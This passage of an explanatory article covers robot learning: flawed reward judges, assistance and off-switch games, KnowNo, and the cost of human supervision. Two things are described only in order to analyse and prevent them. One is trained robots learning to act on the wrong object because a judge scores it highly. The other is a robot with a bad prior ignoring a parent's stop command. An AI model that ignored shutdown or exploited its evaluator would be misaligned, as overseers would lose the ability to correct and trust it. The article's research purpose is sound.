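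The success rate didn't reveal the problem either, because the robot was actually succeeding more often. Training had turned some fumbled attempts into successes and others into wrong-object failures. In a second set of Robometer runs, which started from a different policy, 302 attempts that had previously failed in other ways became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

### Which outcomes grow

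A short calculation explains why both outcomes grew. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving too far from the original policy, which helps the robot keep the skills it already has. Training then tries to maximise

average score − β × KL.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the original policy. It is the sum of p × log(p ÷ p₀) over all outcomes, where p₀ is how often an outcome happened before training and p is how often it happens afterwards. A large β keeps the robot close to its original behaviour.

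For simplicity, suppose every attempt with the same outcome gets the same score. Making an outcome slightly more common changes the quantity above at the rate

score − β × (log(p ÷ p₀) + 1).

At the maximum, this rate is the same for every outcome. Otherwise the robot could gain by doing a little more of one thing and a little less of another. So log(p ÷ p₀) equals score ÷ β plus a constant, which means that

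new frequency is proportional to old frequency × exp(score ÷ β).

When β is large, an outcome becomes more common if its score is above the average for the original attempts, even if it doesn't score higher than success.

Suppose a robot has to take an empty glass to the kitchen while Tom's half-full glass stands next to it. The numbers in the table below are illustrative.

| Outcome | Before training | Score | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.5, if Tom's glass scored 0.10 |
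|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the empty glass | 20% | 0.65 | 36% | 68% | 43% |
| Takes Tom's glass | 15% | 0.60 | 25% | 31% | 11% |
| Takes neither | 65% | 0.10 | 39% | 1% | 46% |

Taking either glass scores well above the pre-training average of 0.285. The judge correctly scores the empty glass higher, and success rises from 20% to 36%, but the robot also takes Tom's glass more often. Stronger training makes this worse at first, as the column for β = 0.1 shows. At β = 0.02 the empty glass's small lead in score dominates, and the robot takes Tom's glass only 6% of the time. But if Tom's glass had scored 0.70, just above the empty one, the robot would take it 90% of the time at the same β.

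Luo and colleagues saw that kind of takeover when they limited training to choosing among 24 fixed random noise patterns that steered the original policy. In one such run with Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

The formula is only approximate for ordinary training, which can create behaviour that the original policy never showed. After Luo and colleagues set β to match the rise in Robometer's score, the formula predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Averaged over eight runs, they rose by 10.0 and 10.2. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of language models, points out that practical training often has little or no KL penalty. Training also updates weights that the network uses for many requests, so a mistake that the judge makes in many of them can spread in ways the formula leaves out.

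### Predicting the failure before training

The formula also applies when two outcomes compete directly. In a second simulated task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The original policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so each time it stacked the decoy, it gave up a chance to stack the correct cube. Decoy stacks should then become more common only if they score higher than correct stacks.

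Robometer gave higher scores to cubes taken from one of the two positions. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong stacks would increase only when a decoy of nearly the same red occupied that position. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in two others.

This suggests a check that developers can make before they train a robot:

1. Record the original policy's attempts.
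2. Label each one a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score them all with the judge.
4. Reject the judge if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace.

The check was correct in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it, and in seven of them they made the prediction before training.

### Putting the drawers back

Luo and colleagues also repaired the reward without human labels. After each simulated attempt, software returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position and redraws the frames. Robometer then scores the new frames, in which a robot that opened only the upper drawer appears to have opened nothing.

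With this reward, success at the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9, almost the same changes as when the reward was true completion. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, the robot's success rate rose from 19% to 82%, and it built no wrong stacks. On the physical cabinet, the robot opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% with the policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores, and it succeeded about as often.

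Training on a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than a millimetre, reduced the robot's successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. In 85 of the original policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer by at least a millimetre.

The repair needs a simulator that records where everything is, so it can't score a robot's practice in a real kitchen. It also needs an instruction that names the relevant objects, and "clear the table" doesn't mention the plates or the jigsaw.

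A more serious limitation for household tasks is that the repair hides damage. If a robot pushes the jigsaw aside while fetching a named plate, the new frames show the puzzle back in place, and the robot scores as well as if it had gone around it. The repair stops the judge from rewarding the robot for moving the wrong thing but does not make the judge penalize it. In the drawer experiment, the share of all attempts, successful or not, that pulled the upper drawer further out still rose by 4.7 points. It rose by 5.0 points with the true measure of completion, which also ignored the upper drawer.

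### Does a more accurate judge teach better?

Lee and colleagues conclude from their correlation of 0.83 that progress on their benchmark is a meaningful guide to usefulness. Luo and colleagues conclude that accuracy isn't enough to tell whether a robot will learn to act on the wrong object. These findings are compatible, because Lee and colleagues measured only how often the trained robots succeeded, and success also rose with both judges in the drawer experiment.

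In 2025 Fluri and colleagues established a more general limit. As Luo and colleagues summarise it, low prediction error in a reward model does not guarantee low *regret*, which is how far a trained policy falls short of the best possible one. The error is measured on the attempts in the test data, but training changes which attempts the robot makes.

Suppose a judge scores 1,000 recordings of a robot clearing a table, again with invented numbers.

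| Type of attempt | Number | Correct score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears the table carefully | 500 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Fails in an obvious way | 490 | 0 | 0 |
| Slides the dishes through the jigsaw | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The judge's average error is only 0.035, but a policy that maximises the judge's score will slide the dishes through the jigsaw every time, with a regret of 1, the largest possible.

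Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a language model can learn extremely slowly even from a judge that ranks every pair of its answers correctly, if the answers the model is likely to give all receive nearly the same score. A judge that works well for training one model can therefore work poorly for another. Something similar may explain why Lee and colleagues' simulated robots learned faster from a judge's progress scores than from its verdicts of success or failure, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

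A benchmark is still useful for ruling out bad judges, such as the one that gave full marks for a closed drawer. But it can't replace testing the judge on attempts by the robot it will train.

### The work of checking the judge

A model such as RoboJev could do much of the labelling that people do now. It had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 95.2% on 268 attempts by a type of robot included in its training data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 93.3% with only four frames per attempt. RoboJev takes about a quarter of a second per attempt on one graphics card, so it could judge the 9,834 attempts from the fleet's busy day in about 42 minutes. This would cost around two dollars, not counting the cost of preparing the video.

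In laboratories missing from its robot training data, however, RoboJev's balanced accuracy fell to 78.2%, and GPT-6 Astra's was 77.8%. If half the fleet's attempts had succeeded, RoboJev would mislabel about 2,100 attempts in a day at that accuracy. Chen suggests labelling some local attempts before choosing how high a probability should count as success. He hasn't yet measured whether a robot learns well from RoboJev's judgments.

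A model judge reduces human work when people can check it by labelling a few attempts and then trust it with many more. Luo and colleagues' check used 120 to 512 labelled attempts, while a single training run had 5,040 attempts. A company that teaches thousands of robots to open the same cabinet would save a lot of work. But someone has to repeat the check for each new task or starting policy, because whether the judge can be trusted depends on what the robot already does.

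The check also covers only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to look for, so a person who leaves the labelling to a model still has to inspect samples for other kinds, such as a scratched table.

Some outcomes can't be judged from video. A person who labelled 200 clips for Chen, each from a different public dataset, couldn't tell in 65 of them whether the robot had succeeded. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer can't measure contact forces, so it may not detect a weak grip until the object falls.

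A second model used to check the first may make the same mistakes. Robometer and RoboReward 8B were both built on versions of Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model from Alibaba. On the original policy's attempts, RoboReward 8B gave wrong-object failures and successes the same average score, 0.95 out of 1, so it would not have caught Robometer's mistake.

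## When the robot should ask

Suppose the family's robot finds a used paper napkin on the table with a child's drawing on it, and could either throw it away or keep it. A camera can't show whether anyone wants the drawing, so a model that judges recordings can't be used to decide. Anyone in the family could tell the robot in a second, but they may not want to be asked about every napkin.

According to decision theory, a robot should ask a question when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the penalty for interrupting. This gain, called the *value of information*, is how much better the robot expects to do with the answer than with its best guess. In the table below, the robot loses 20 points for binning a wanted drawing, 1 for keeping an unwanted napkin and 0.5 for asking a question. A correct answer prevents either mistake, so the gain equals the smaller of the two expected losses.

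| Chance that someone wants the drawing | Expected loss from binning it | Expected loss from keeping it | Gain from an answer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.2 | Bin it |
| 5% | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Ask |
| 10% | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | Ask |
| 60% | 12.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Keep it |

Under these assumptions, the robot should ask when the chance that someone wants the drawing is between 2.5% and 50%. At 5%, it is nearly sure that nobody wants the drawing, but it should still ask because throwing away a wanted drawing would be a serious mistake. At 60%, it is much less sure, but it can keep the napkin without asking because keeping an unwanted one does little harm.

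Asking helps less if the answer may be wrong. When there is a 10% chance that someone wants the drawing, the gain from asking falls from 0.9 to 0.61 if the person answers wrongly one time in ten. If they are wrong one time in five, the gain is only 0.32, and the robot should keep the napkin without asking. The robot can also gain more from a question by reusing the answer. When the chance that someone wants the drawing is 60%, asking about a single napkin isn't worthwhile, but an answer that settles the next ten is worth 4 points.

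### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described a game in which a robot has a reason to learn what a person wants. It is now usually known as an *assistance game*, and it works as follows:

1. Chance draws the person's wishes from a probability distribution that both players know. Only the person sees the result.
2. At each step, the person and the robot both see the state of the world and choose an action.
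3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the person's wishes, and each sees what the other did.

The robot's goal is always to maximise the person's reward. If it learns that the person wants coffee in the morning, it makes them coffee but doesn't want any itself. The person benefits from teaching the robot what they want. The robot also benefits from finding out, because its score depends on wishes it can't see, so nobody has to program a separate incentive to ask questions.

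In the paper's example, a person makes two office supplies, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Two staples are then worth 1.02, and one of each is worth 1.00. But if the person makes two staples, a robot that takes the choice at face value would infer a strong preference and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore does better by giving up 0.02 points to make their wishes clear.

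Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that once the robot can learn nothing more, it should maximise the average of the rewards it considers possible, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. If the family has gone to bed and the robot puts the chance that someone wants the drawing at 10%, it should keep the napkin.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies similar reasoning to a robot that a person can switch off. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or let the person decide whether it should go ahead. Suppose the action is binning the napkin, which is worth 1 point if nobody wants the drawing and −20 if somebody does.

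| What the robot does | Expected value at a 10% chance that someone wants the drawing |
|---|---|
| Bins the napkin immediately | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Lets the person decide | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 |

If the person always decides correctly and taking up their time has no downside, letting them decide is never worse than the other options. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either well or badly, but makes no difference if the robot is certain.

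### A robot that is sure and wrong

The main objection is that the robot may have the wrong prior, meaning its beliefs before it observes the person. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), "Nature" draws the value of the robot's action from a probability distribution. A real robot must get its distribution from designers or training data, and either source may be wrong. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) gives scenarios in which errors in the robot's reward function remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands.

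Suppose the robot has learned from homes where people throw all their napkins away, and it puts the chance that someone wants the drawing at 0.1%. It expects to gain only 0.02 points from asking, so it doesn't ask and heads for the bin. The child's mother tells it to stop. If the robot assumes that people make a mistake one time in ten, her command raises its estimate only to about 0.9%. Binning the napkin still has an expected value of 0.81 points, so the robot ignores her. A robot with an initial estimate of 10% would have raised it to 50% and stopped.

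*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) likewise notes that such a robot may ignore a shutdown command if the person is likely to choose badly. Sometimes this is right, for example if a toddler shouts "stop" for fun. But a robot with a bad prior makes the same calculation and is just as confident in the result.

One reply is to give the robot a better model of people. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a much faster way to solve assistance games without having to assume the person is rational. The robot can then allow for human mistakes, but somebody still has to tell it which mistakes to expect. In the napkin example, the robot ignored the mother partly because it allowed for mistakes.

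Another reply is to work out when the robot can be trusted to stop. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot in an assistance game respects shutdown requests under four conditions:

- The robot can work out the person's private information from what it observes.
- It can control whether it shuts down.
- The person never requests a shutdown when it isn't needed.
- Apart from the private information, the robot knows everything the person observes.

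A family could hardly guarantee these conditions. The first assumes that the prior is correct, and a tired parent will occasionally break the third.

The most convincing reply is to make the robot obey a stop command regardless of its own estimates. Carey suggests looking for systems that depend on one small, verified module being correct, rather than the entire prior or reward function. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes separate objectives in a strict order, so that the robot considers its task only after meeting its safety requirements. The paper also proves that no single reward can satisfy all five of its criteria for accepting correction in every environment it considers.

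A robot built this way would stop when the mother told it to, however sure it was about the napkin. But it wouldn't ask her first, so she would have to be in the room and notice what it was doing. Designers could make the robot ask more often by never letting its estimate fall below, say, 3%. With the numbers above, it would then ask about every napkin it was about to bin.

### KnowNo

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced a practical method called KnowNo for robots that use a language model to plan. It doesn't require a list of everything the person might want. At each decision, the robot does the following:

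1. The language model reads the instruction and a text description of the scene, and writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. Software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct. The probability it gives each letter is that option's score. Scoring letters avoids a bias caused by some steps taking more words to describe than others.
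3. The robot keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option survives, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from a statistical method called *conformal prediction*, which uses example scenes where people have marked the correct option. Suppose there are nine such scenes, and the model gave the correct options these scores, from highest to lowest:

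0.92, 0.85, 0.80, 0.74, 0.66, 0.51, 0.40, 0.30, 0.12.

To keep the correct option at least 80% of the time, the method adds one to the number of scenes, multiplies by 0.8, and rounds up if necessary. Here this gives 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-highest score, 0.30. The table below applies this threshold to two napkins, again with invented scores.

| Option | Napkin with a drawing | Crumpled napkin |
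|---|---|---|
| A. Put it in the bin | **0.52** | **0.91** |
| B. Put it on the sideboard | **0.34** | 0.03 |
| C. Leave it on the table | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| D. Wipe the table with it | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| E. An option not listed here | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The robot bins the crumpled napkin without asking. If the napkin has a drawing on it, the robot can't rule out either binning it or putting it on the sideboard, so it asks which to do.

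This works even if the model's scores are poor estimates of probability. If the new scene comes from the same source as the nine examples, its correct option is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth among the ten scores. It falls below the threshold only if it ranks ninth or tenth, so it meets the threshold 80% of the time. A higher target requires more examples, with at least 19 for 95%. Ren and colleagues used 400, which took about an hour and a half to label for tasks with a single decision.

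The guarantee depends on future scenes resembling the examples, so it may fail if a child starts drawing on napkins after the calibration. The intended action also has to be among the candidates. If the family wants to photograph the drawing and then bin the napkin, option E is correct, but its score of 0.02 is too low for the robot to keep it. The robot would offer only the bin or the sideboard, and the person would have to stop it. Ren and colleagues also assume that people answer correctly, that the text describes the scene accurately and that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses.

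Even if all this holds, the guarantee covers only the average over all scenes. If one napkin in 20 has a drawing that somebody wants, a robot could meet a 95% target while throwing away every one of those drawings. KnowNo's threshold also treats all mistakes as equally bad, even though losing a drawing matters more than leaving a napkin behind.

In tests on real robots, KnowNo met its targets for choosing the right plan but needed a lot of help. One robot sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, which its instructions only partly described. With a target of 75%, it completed 74% of trials, compared with 38% when it never asked. But it asked for help in 58% of steps and 92% of trials. Ren and colleagues had made the tasks ambiguous on purpose, so a robot doing ordinary chores might ask less often.

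A weaker language model can still meet the target success rate by asking for help more often. In an office-kitchen task with a target of 85%, GPT-3.5 and the original model both chose the right plan 87% of the time, but GPT-3.5 needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the original model.

### Doubt about the request and lack of skill

KnowNo assumes that once the robot knows what to do, it can do it. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, February 2026) drops that assumption. The robot's policy proposes ten sequences of movements, and a second network predicts what each would look like. A vision-language model describes the predicted results in words and scores them against the instruction, along with the option "none of the above". Conformal prediction again sets the threshold.

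| Options that survive | What the robot concludes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| One movement | It knows what to do and can do it | Acts |
| Several options | The request is unclear | Asks a question |
| Only "none of the above" | It lacks the skill | Requests a physical correction |

Yuan and colleagues also reduced the model's overconfidence by having it list what the person might mean before scoring the options. When someone says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and all ten proposals use the right-hand hole, a model may choose that hole. Listing the possible meanings brings up the possibility that the person is left-handed, which raises the score of "none of the above".

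In a test of the method, a real robot arm had to put a cup in one of two bins, with 20 trials using ambiguous instructions. An earlier method with an uncalibrated judge succeeded in 50% of trials and chose a wrong action in 40%. With calibration and questions, the robot succeeded in 65% and chose a wrong action in 10%. Its success rate reached 80% after it also learned from physical corrections.

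However, the test instructions came from the same list as the calibration instructions, so they met the requirement for similar cases better than instructions in a home would. The guarantee also assumes that the predictions and descriptions of each movement are correct. If the second network fails to predict that a sleeve will brush the jigsaw, the robot won't ask about it.

### Choosing the question

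A robot that decides to ask also needs a question the person can answer. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) have the robot ask about the feature that is expected to narrow down the possible objects most. They measure this by *information gain*, the uncertainty before the answer minus the average uncertainty after it.

Suppose someone asks a robot for a cup and there are four, each equally likely to be the one they want. Two are red, one is blue and one is green. The robot starts with 2 bits of uncertainty, the equivalent of two yes-or-no questions. If it asks about colour, half the time the answer is "red", which leaves 1 bit, and otherwise the answer identifies the cup. An average of 0.5 bits remains, so asking about colour gains 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits. If two of the cups are large and two are small, asking about size gains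 only 1 bit, so the robot asks about colour.

When two features have the same information gain, the robot asks about the one people remember more easily, as measured in a survey of 1,200 people. In a crowdsourced test based on 120 scenes, the first question was enough to identify the right object 88.5% of the time. Terashima and colleagues excluded objects that the vision-language model had failed to detect, so a robot in a cluttered kitchen would probably do worse.

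### Putting a price on interruptions

Researchers also need a way to compare a robot that asks often with one that makes more mistakes. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, proposed a measure called clarification utility:

utility = accuracy ÷ (1 + questions per step).

In one study, robots helped simulated people in simulated homes over several days, with 12 decisions a day. Robots that could ask questions generally understood the person's needs better than those that couldn't. The robots that asked most often didn't achieve the highest utility, and those that learned when to ask were highly accurate while asking fewer questions. The simulated people always answered correctly and never got annoyed.

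The measure is easy to calculate, but it penalizes questions in a strange way. Suppose one robot never asks a question and gets 60% of steps right, for a utility of 0.60. Another asks at every second step and gets 85% right. Its utility is 0.85 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.57, so it ranks lower even though it makes fewer than half as many mistakes.

If a robot gets C steps right out of T and asks K questions, its utility is C ÷ (T + K). One more question adds 1 to the denominator, so it raises the utility only if it adds more than the current utility to the expected number of correct steps. A robot with a utility of 0.9 should therefore ask only if the question has more than a 90% chance of turning a mistake into a success, while for a robot with a utility of 0.3 the chance need only be more than 30%.

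This penalises questions more heavily as the robot improves, regardless of how much they burden the person. The measure also ignores how serious a mistake is. If there is a 10% chance that someone wants the drawing, a robot trying to maximise its utility would bin the napkin without asking unless its utility was below 0.1. The measure could be reasonable for choosing which mug to fetch, if asking is almost as annoying as getting the wrong mug, but it isn't suitable when a mistake destroys something.

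He and colleagues acknowledge that their measure gives every question the same cost. One of their own training methods does better, because it sets separate costs for questions and errors. The robot asks when its estimate that a question is needed exceeds

cost of asking ÷ cost of an error.

For binning the napkin, this is 0.5 ÷ 20 = 2.5%, the same lower limit as in the first example. Reporting accuracy and the number of questions separately would let each family decide how to weigh mistakes against questions.

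### Confident errors

All these methods need some sign that the robot might be wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether recent models provide one. They used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes pieces to an AI partner that has to pick them out from 24 similar ones. The researchers gave models the instructions from these recordings, counted how often the models asked for clarification, and had them state how likely each piece was to be the right one.

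When the pieces were shown as images, GPT-5 asked a question in 16.7% of turns, GPT-5.5 in 6.2% and GPT-4.1 in 3.5%. GPT-5.5 rarely asked even though about a third of its placements were wrong in a comparison using images. GPT-5's questions were at least somewhat well aimed, but it didn't ask in most of the turns that had gone wrong. It asked in 22.3% of the turns where the AI partner in the original recording had chosen the wrong piece, and in 11.1% of those where the partner had chosen correctly.

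The models asked more when their stated uncertainty was higher, but this uncertainty was a poor guide to their mistakes. When a wrong placement was compared with a correct one, the wrong one had the higher uncertainty only 55% to 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Flagging every placement with above-median uncertainty would catch 57% to 68% of the errors, but would also flag 41% to 48% of the correct placements.

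Vague instructions increased both the models' errors and their stated uncertainty, but adding similar pieces raised errors from 19% to 50% and hardly changed the uncertainty. The models often switched from the correct piece to a similar one and were almost as confident in the new choice. A household robot might likewise pick up the napkin with the drawing and be confident that it is the one it was told to bin.

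Calibration can compensate for such mistakes on average, but only by lowering the threshold for every scene. If the model scores the correct option very low in many of the examples, the robot will have to ask about many napkins to catch the few that matter.

When a robot doesn't ask, people can't easily catch its mistakes themselves. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 participants recorded turns from a task in which an AI placed pieces, and asked what they would do next. Those who saw only the AI's usual messages, and not the pieces it had placed, accepted 78% of wrong placements and 79% of correct ones. Another group also saw a precise description of each chosen piece, and expressions of doubt about roughly half of the wrong placements. They accepted 36% of wrong placements and 74% of correct ones. When the doubts instead followed the model's own stated uncertainty, participants accepted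 50% of wrong placements and only 60% of correct ones.

The descriptions helped even without any expression of doubt. They reduced acceptance of wrong placements to 57% and left acceptance of correct ones at 79%. A robot can describe its next action even when it is confidently mistaken. If it says "I'm putting the napkin with the horse on it in the bin", a family member who is there to hear it can object.

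## How much human attention teaching takes

Being there to hear the robot takes attention. How much depends on what one counts, and people often confuse four quantities:

- *Teaching time* is the number of minutes people spend demonstrating, correcting and judging before the robot can do a task.
- The *intervention rate* is how often a person steps in per hour of the robot's work.
- *Robots per supervisor* is how many robots one person looks after at once.
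- *Idle watching* is the time a person spends monitoring a robot without doing anything.

The table below compares three robots, using invented figures. Each intervention lasts one minute.

| | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching time | 20 min | 1,200 min | 10 min |
| Interventions per hour | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6 |
| Robots per supervisor | 1 | 20 | 8 |
| Idle watching per robot-hour | 59.9 min | 2.9 min | 1.5 min |
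| Total attention per robot-hour | 60.2 min | 15 min | 7.6 min |

The last row assumes that each robot works for 100 hours:

total = teaching time ÷ hours of work + 60 ÷ robots per supervisor.

Robot A saves no labour, because someone watches it the whole time even though it needs help only once in ten hours. Robot C needs help every ten minutes but takes the least attention, because its supervisor also looks after seven other robots. The order changes again if 100 homes share what Robot B has learned, because its teaching time then adds almost nothing and the total attention it needs falls to 3.1 minutes.

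Robots that share a supervisor sometimes have to wait for help. A robot like C needs help a tenth of the time. If eight of them share a supervisor and need help independently, then when one needs help, there is a 52% chance that at least one of the other seven does too. A robot can safely wait while it has a firm grip on a plate, but not while the plate is slipping.

The intervention rate also omits work between attempts. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), defines autonomy by how far a robot depends on people to carry out tasks, recover from failures and keep operating. By that definition, resetting the scene counts as dependence, as does taking over from the robot. If a robot practises clearing a table in five-minute attempts and someone takes two minutes to lay the table again after each, an hour of practice takes 24 minutes of that person's time,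 even with no interventions.

Gao and colleagues also warn that although fewer interventions may reduce costs, withholding necessary help can make a robot less safe or prevent it from finishing its task. A company could lower its intervention rate simply by telling supervisors to wait longer before stepping in.

### The fewest answers that could be enough

Information theory sets a lower limit on how much a person has to tell the robot. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so the robot needs at least log₂ N answers on average to identify which of N equally likely interpretations of a request the person meant.

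The instruction "clear the table" might leave three details open: whether the dishes go in the sink or the dishwasher, whether the half-full glass stays, and whether the jigsaw stays. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 readings, so the robot needs log₂ 8 = 3 answers to identify the intended one.

A good prior lowers this number. When some readings are more likely than others, the limit becomes the *entropy*, the sum of p × log₂(1 ÷ p) over all readings, where p is each reading's probability. The table below shows the effect if the robot is equally confident in its guess about each detail and the details are independent.

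| Confidence in each guess | Lower limit on answers | Best average the robot can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 1.41 | 1.60 |
| 99% | 0.24 | 1.06 |

If each of the robot's three guesses has an independent 90% chance of being right, the robot should first ask whether all three are right. The answer will be yes 73% of the time, and then it needs no more questions.

The best average never falls below one question an evening, because a robot that has to be certain must always ask something. At 99%, it could skip the question and misread the request on about 3% of evenings. Pretraining can therefore remove most of the questions, but the robot can drop the last one only if the family accepts some mistakes.

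The limit can also be too low or too high for a real home. If people answer wrongly one time in ten, each answer carries at most 0.53 bits, so the robot needs nearly twice as many answers. But a sentence can carry far more than one bit. "Put the jigsaw on the piano" also gives the robot an option that wasn't among its eight readings, which it couldn't have learned from any number of answers about those eight.

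### How often the robot has to surprise someone

A robot can also start work without settling every detail and learn from its mistakes. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how many mistakes it might make over a long series of different tasks for the same person.

"Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning" divides the robot's objective into two parts. The robot knows the part specific to the current task, such as getting the plates to the kitchen, but not the part that applies to every task, such as how much the person minds noise or damage. For each task, the robot proposes a way of doing it. If the proposal falls short of the best one by more than a tolerance ε, the person is surprised and demonstrates the best behaviour. Otherwise the person does nothing.

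A simplified case with one unknown number shows why the surprises eventually stop. Suppose a family will accept a detour up to a certain length to protect its jigsaw, and the robot knows only that the limit is between 0 and 64 seconds. It guesses 32. One evening the detour would take 20 seconds, so the robot takes it. The family thinks this is too long and shows the robot the direct route. The robot now knows that the limit is between 0 and 20 seconds.

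A surprise happens only when the detour lies between the robot's guess and the true limit. If the robot always guesses the middle of the remaining range, each surprise therefore rules out at least half of that range. After five surprises the range is at most two seconds wide, so the robot's guess is off by at most one second.

With d unknown numbers, the range becomes a region in d dimensions. The robot acts as if the truth were at the region's centre, and each surprise rules out everything on one side of a cut through that centre. Amin and colleagues prove that

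number of surprises ≤ 2d(d + 1) × log(4√d ÷ ε),

where each unknown number lies between −1 and 1. With ε = 0.1, the limit is about 102 surprises for three unknown numbers and 1,065 for ten. Making the tolerance ten times stricter raises the second figure only to 1,571. The number of things the robot has to learn about a family therefore matters much more than how precisely it has to learn them.

This guarantee covers even the most awkward series of tasks, so an ordinary family would probably see fewer surprises. But Amin and colleagues show that a badly chosen series can force any method to make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to d × log(1 ÷ ε).

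A robot that could choose its own tasks would need far fewer demonstrations. The number would grow only with log(1 ÷ ε), regardless of d, because each demonstration could halve the range of possible values for every unknown number at once. But a household robot can't control a family's activities to get the tasks it would choose.

The theorem makes several assumptions that are hard to meet in a home:

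- The unknown part of the objective never changes.
- The person always demonstrates the best behaviour.
- The robot knows how its actions affect each environment.
- The d numbers cover everything the person cares about.
- The person evaluates every proposal.

The second assumption can be relaxed slightly. The guarantee still holds if the person shows single attempts instead of a complete way of behaving, but the limit on mistakes grows roughly with 1/ε², so a tolerance ten times stricter could mean about a hundred times as many mistakes.

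Under the last assumption, the theorem limits how often people have to demonstrate, but not how long they have to watch. Amin and colleagues reply that the person only has to say whether a proposal is good enough, and that a shortfall nobody notices arguably isn't a mistake. That is reasonable if the shortfall is a detour of a few seconds, but not if it is a gas hob left on. They also point out that the person can stop supervising once the robot has identified the unknown part of the objective, but a robot that can't choose its tasks can't ensure that this happens.

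### Spending attention on purpose

In HG-DAgger, a person decides when to take over. In 2021 Ryan Hoque and colleagues introduced ThriftyDAgger, in which the person sets a budget for interventions and the robot decides when to use it. The robot asks for help when a situation is novel or when it estimates a high risk of failure, according to *SimPT* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026).

Hoque and colleagues had ten people supervise three simulated robots while doing a separate task that required concentration. Compared with the next best method, ThriftyDAgger improved the people's performance by 58% and the robots' by 80%. When robots request help, people can do something else between requests instead of watching for trouble. But a robot that asks only when a situation is novel or difficult might not ask before pushing aside a jigsaw that has been on the table all week, because the jigsaw is familiar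 and easy to move.

Fleet-DAgger, which Hoque and colleagues published in 2022, shares a few supervisors among many robots. Its measure of success, the *return on human effort*, is roughly the fleet's total reward divided by the human effort it uses. A fleet that clears 120 tables with three hours of help (40 tables per hour of help) has a higher return than one that clears 150 with six hours (25 per hour). In simulations with 100 robots, the best way of assigning supervisors achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives.

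Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025) proposed a simpler rule, called SPARQ, in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. The robot asks for help if its progress gets worse or hasn't improved for a set number of steps, as long as it has requests left and has waited long enough since the last one. They tested SPARQ on a simulated arm that learned to pick up a cube.

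| When the robot asked | Final success rate | Share of feedback budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% |
| At every opportunity | 100% | 26.6% |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% |
| When progress stalled (SPARQ) | 100% | 13.2% |

SPARQ needed half as much feedback as asking at every opportunity, but so did a method that asked at random. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H think the task was so simple that help was about equally useful at any time. They add that SPARQ spreads its requests more evenly, which could spare operators tiring bursts of work. The experiment shows that much of the feedback was unnecessary, but not that SPARQ chose the right moments to ask. SPARQ's rule would also miss a robot that damages the jigsaw while making good progress.

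People can also save time by producing each example faster. Teaching a robot to recover from failures by remote control is slow, because someone has to get the robot into a failed state, check it, steer the correction and reset the scene. In *EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a person wearing a camera sets up the failure and then fixes it, both by hand. This produced about ten times as many usable recoveries per operator hour as remote control. The comparison is unusually thorough because it includes time spent on setup, resets and discarded attempts.

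The robot uses the recordings of human hands to learn when a correction is needed and how large it should be. It doesn't copy the hands' movements, because a hand doesn't move like a gripper. It learns how to move from recoveries that people performed by steering the robot.

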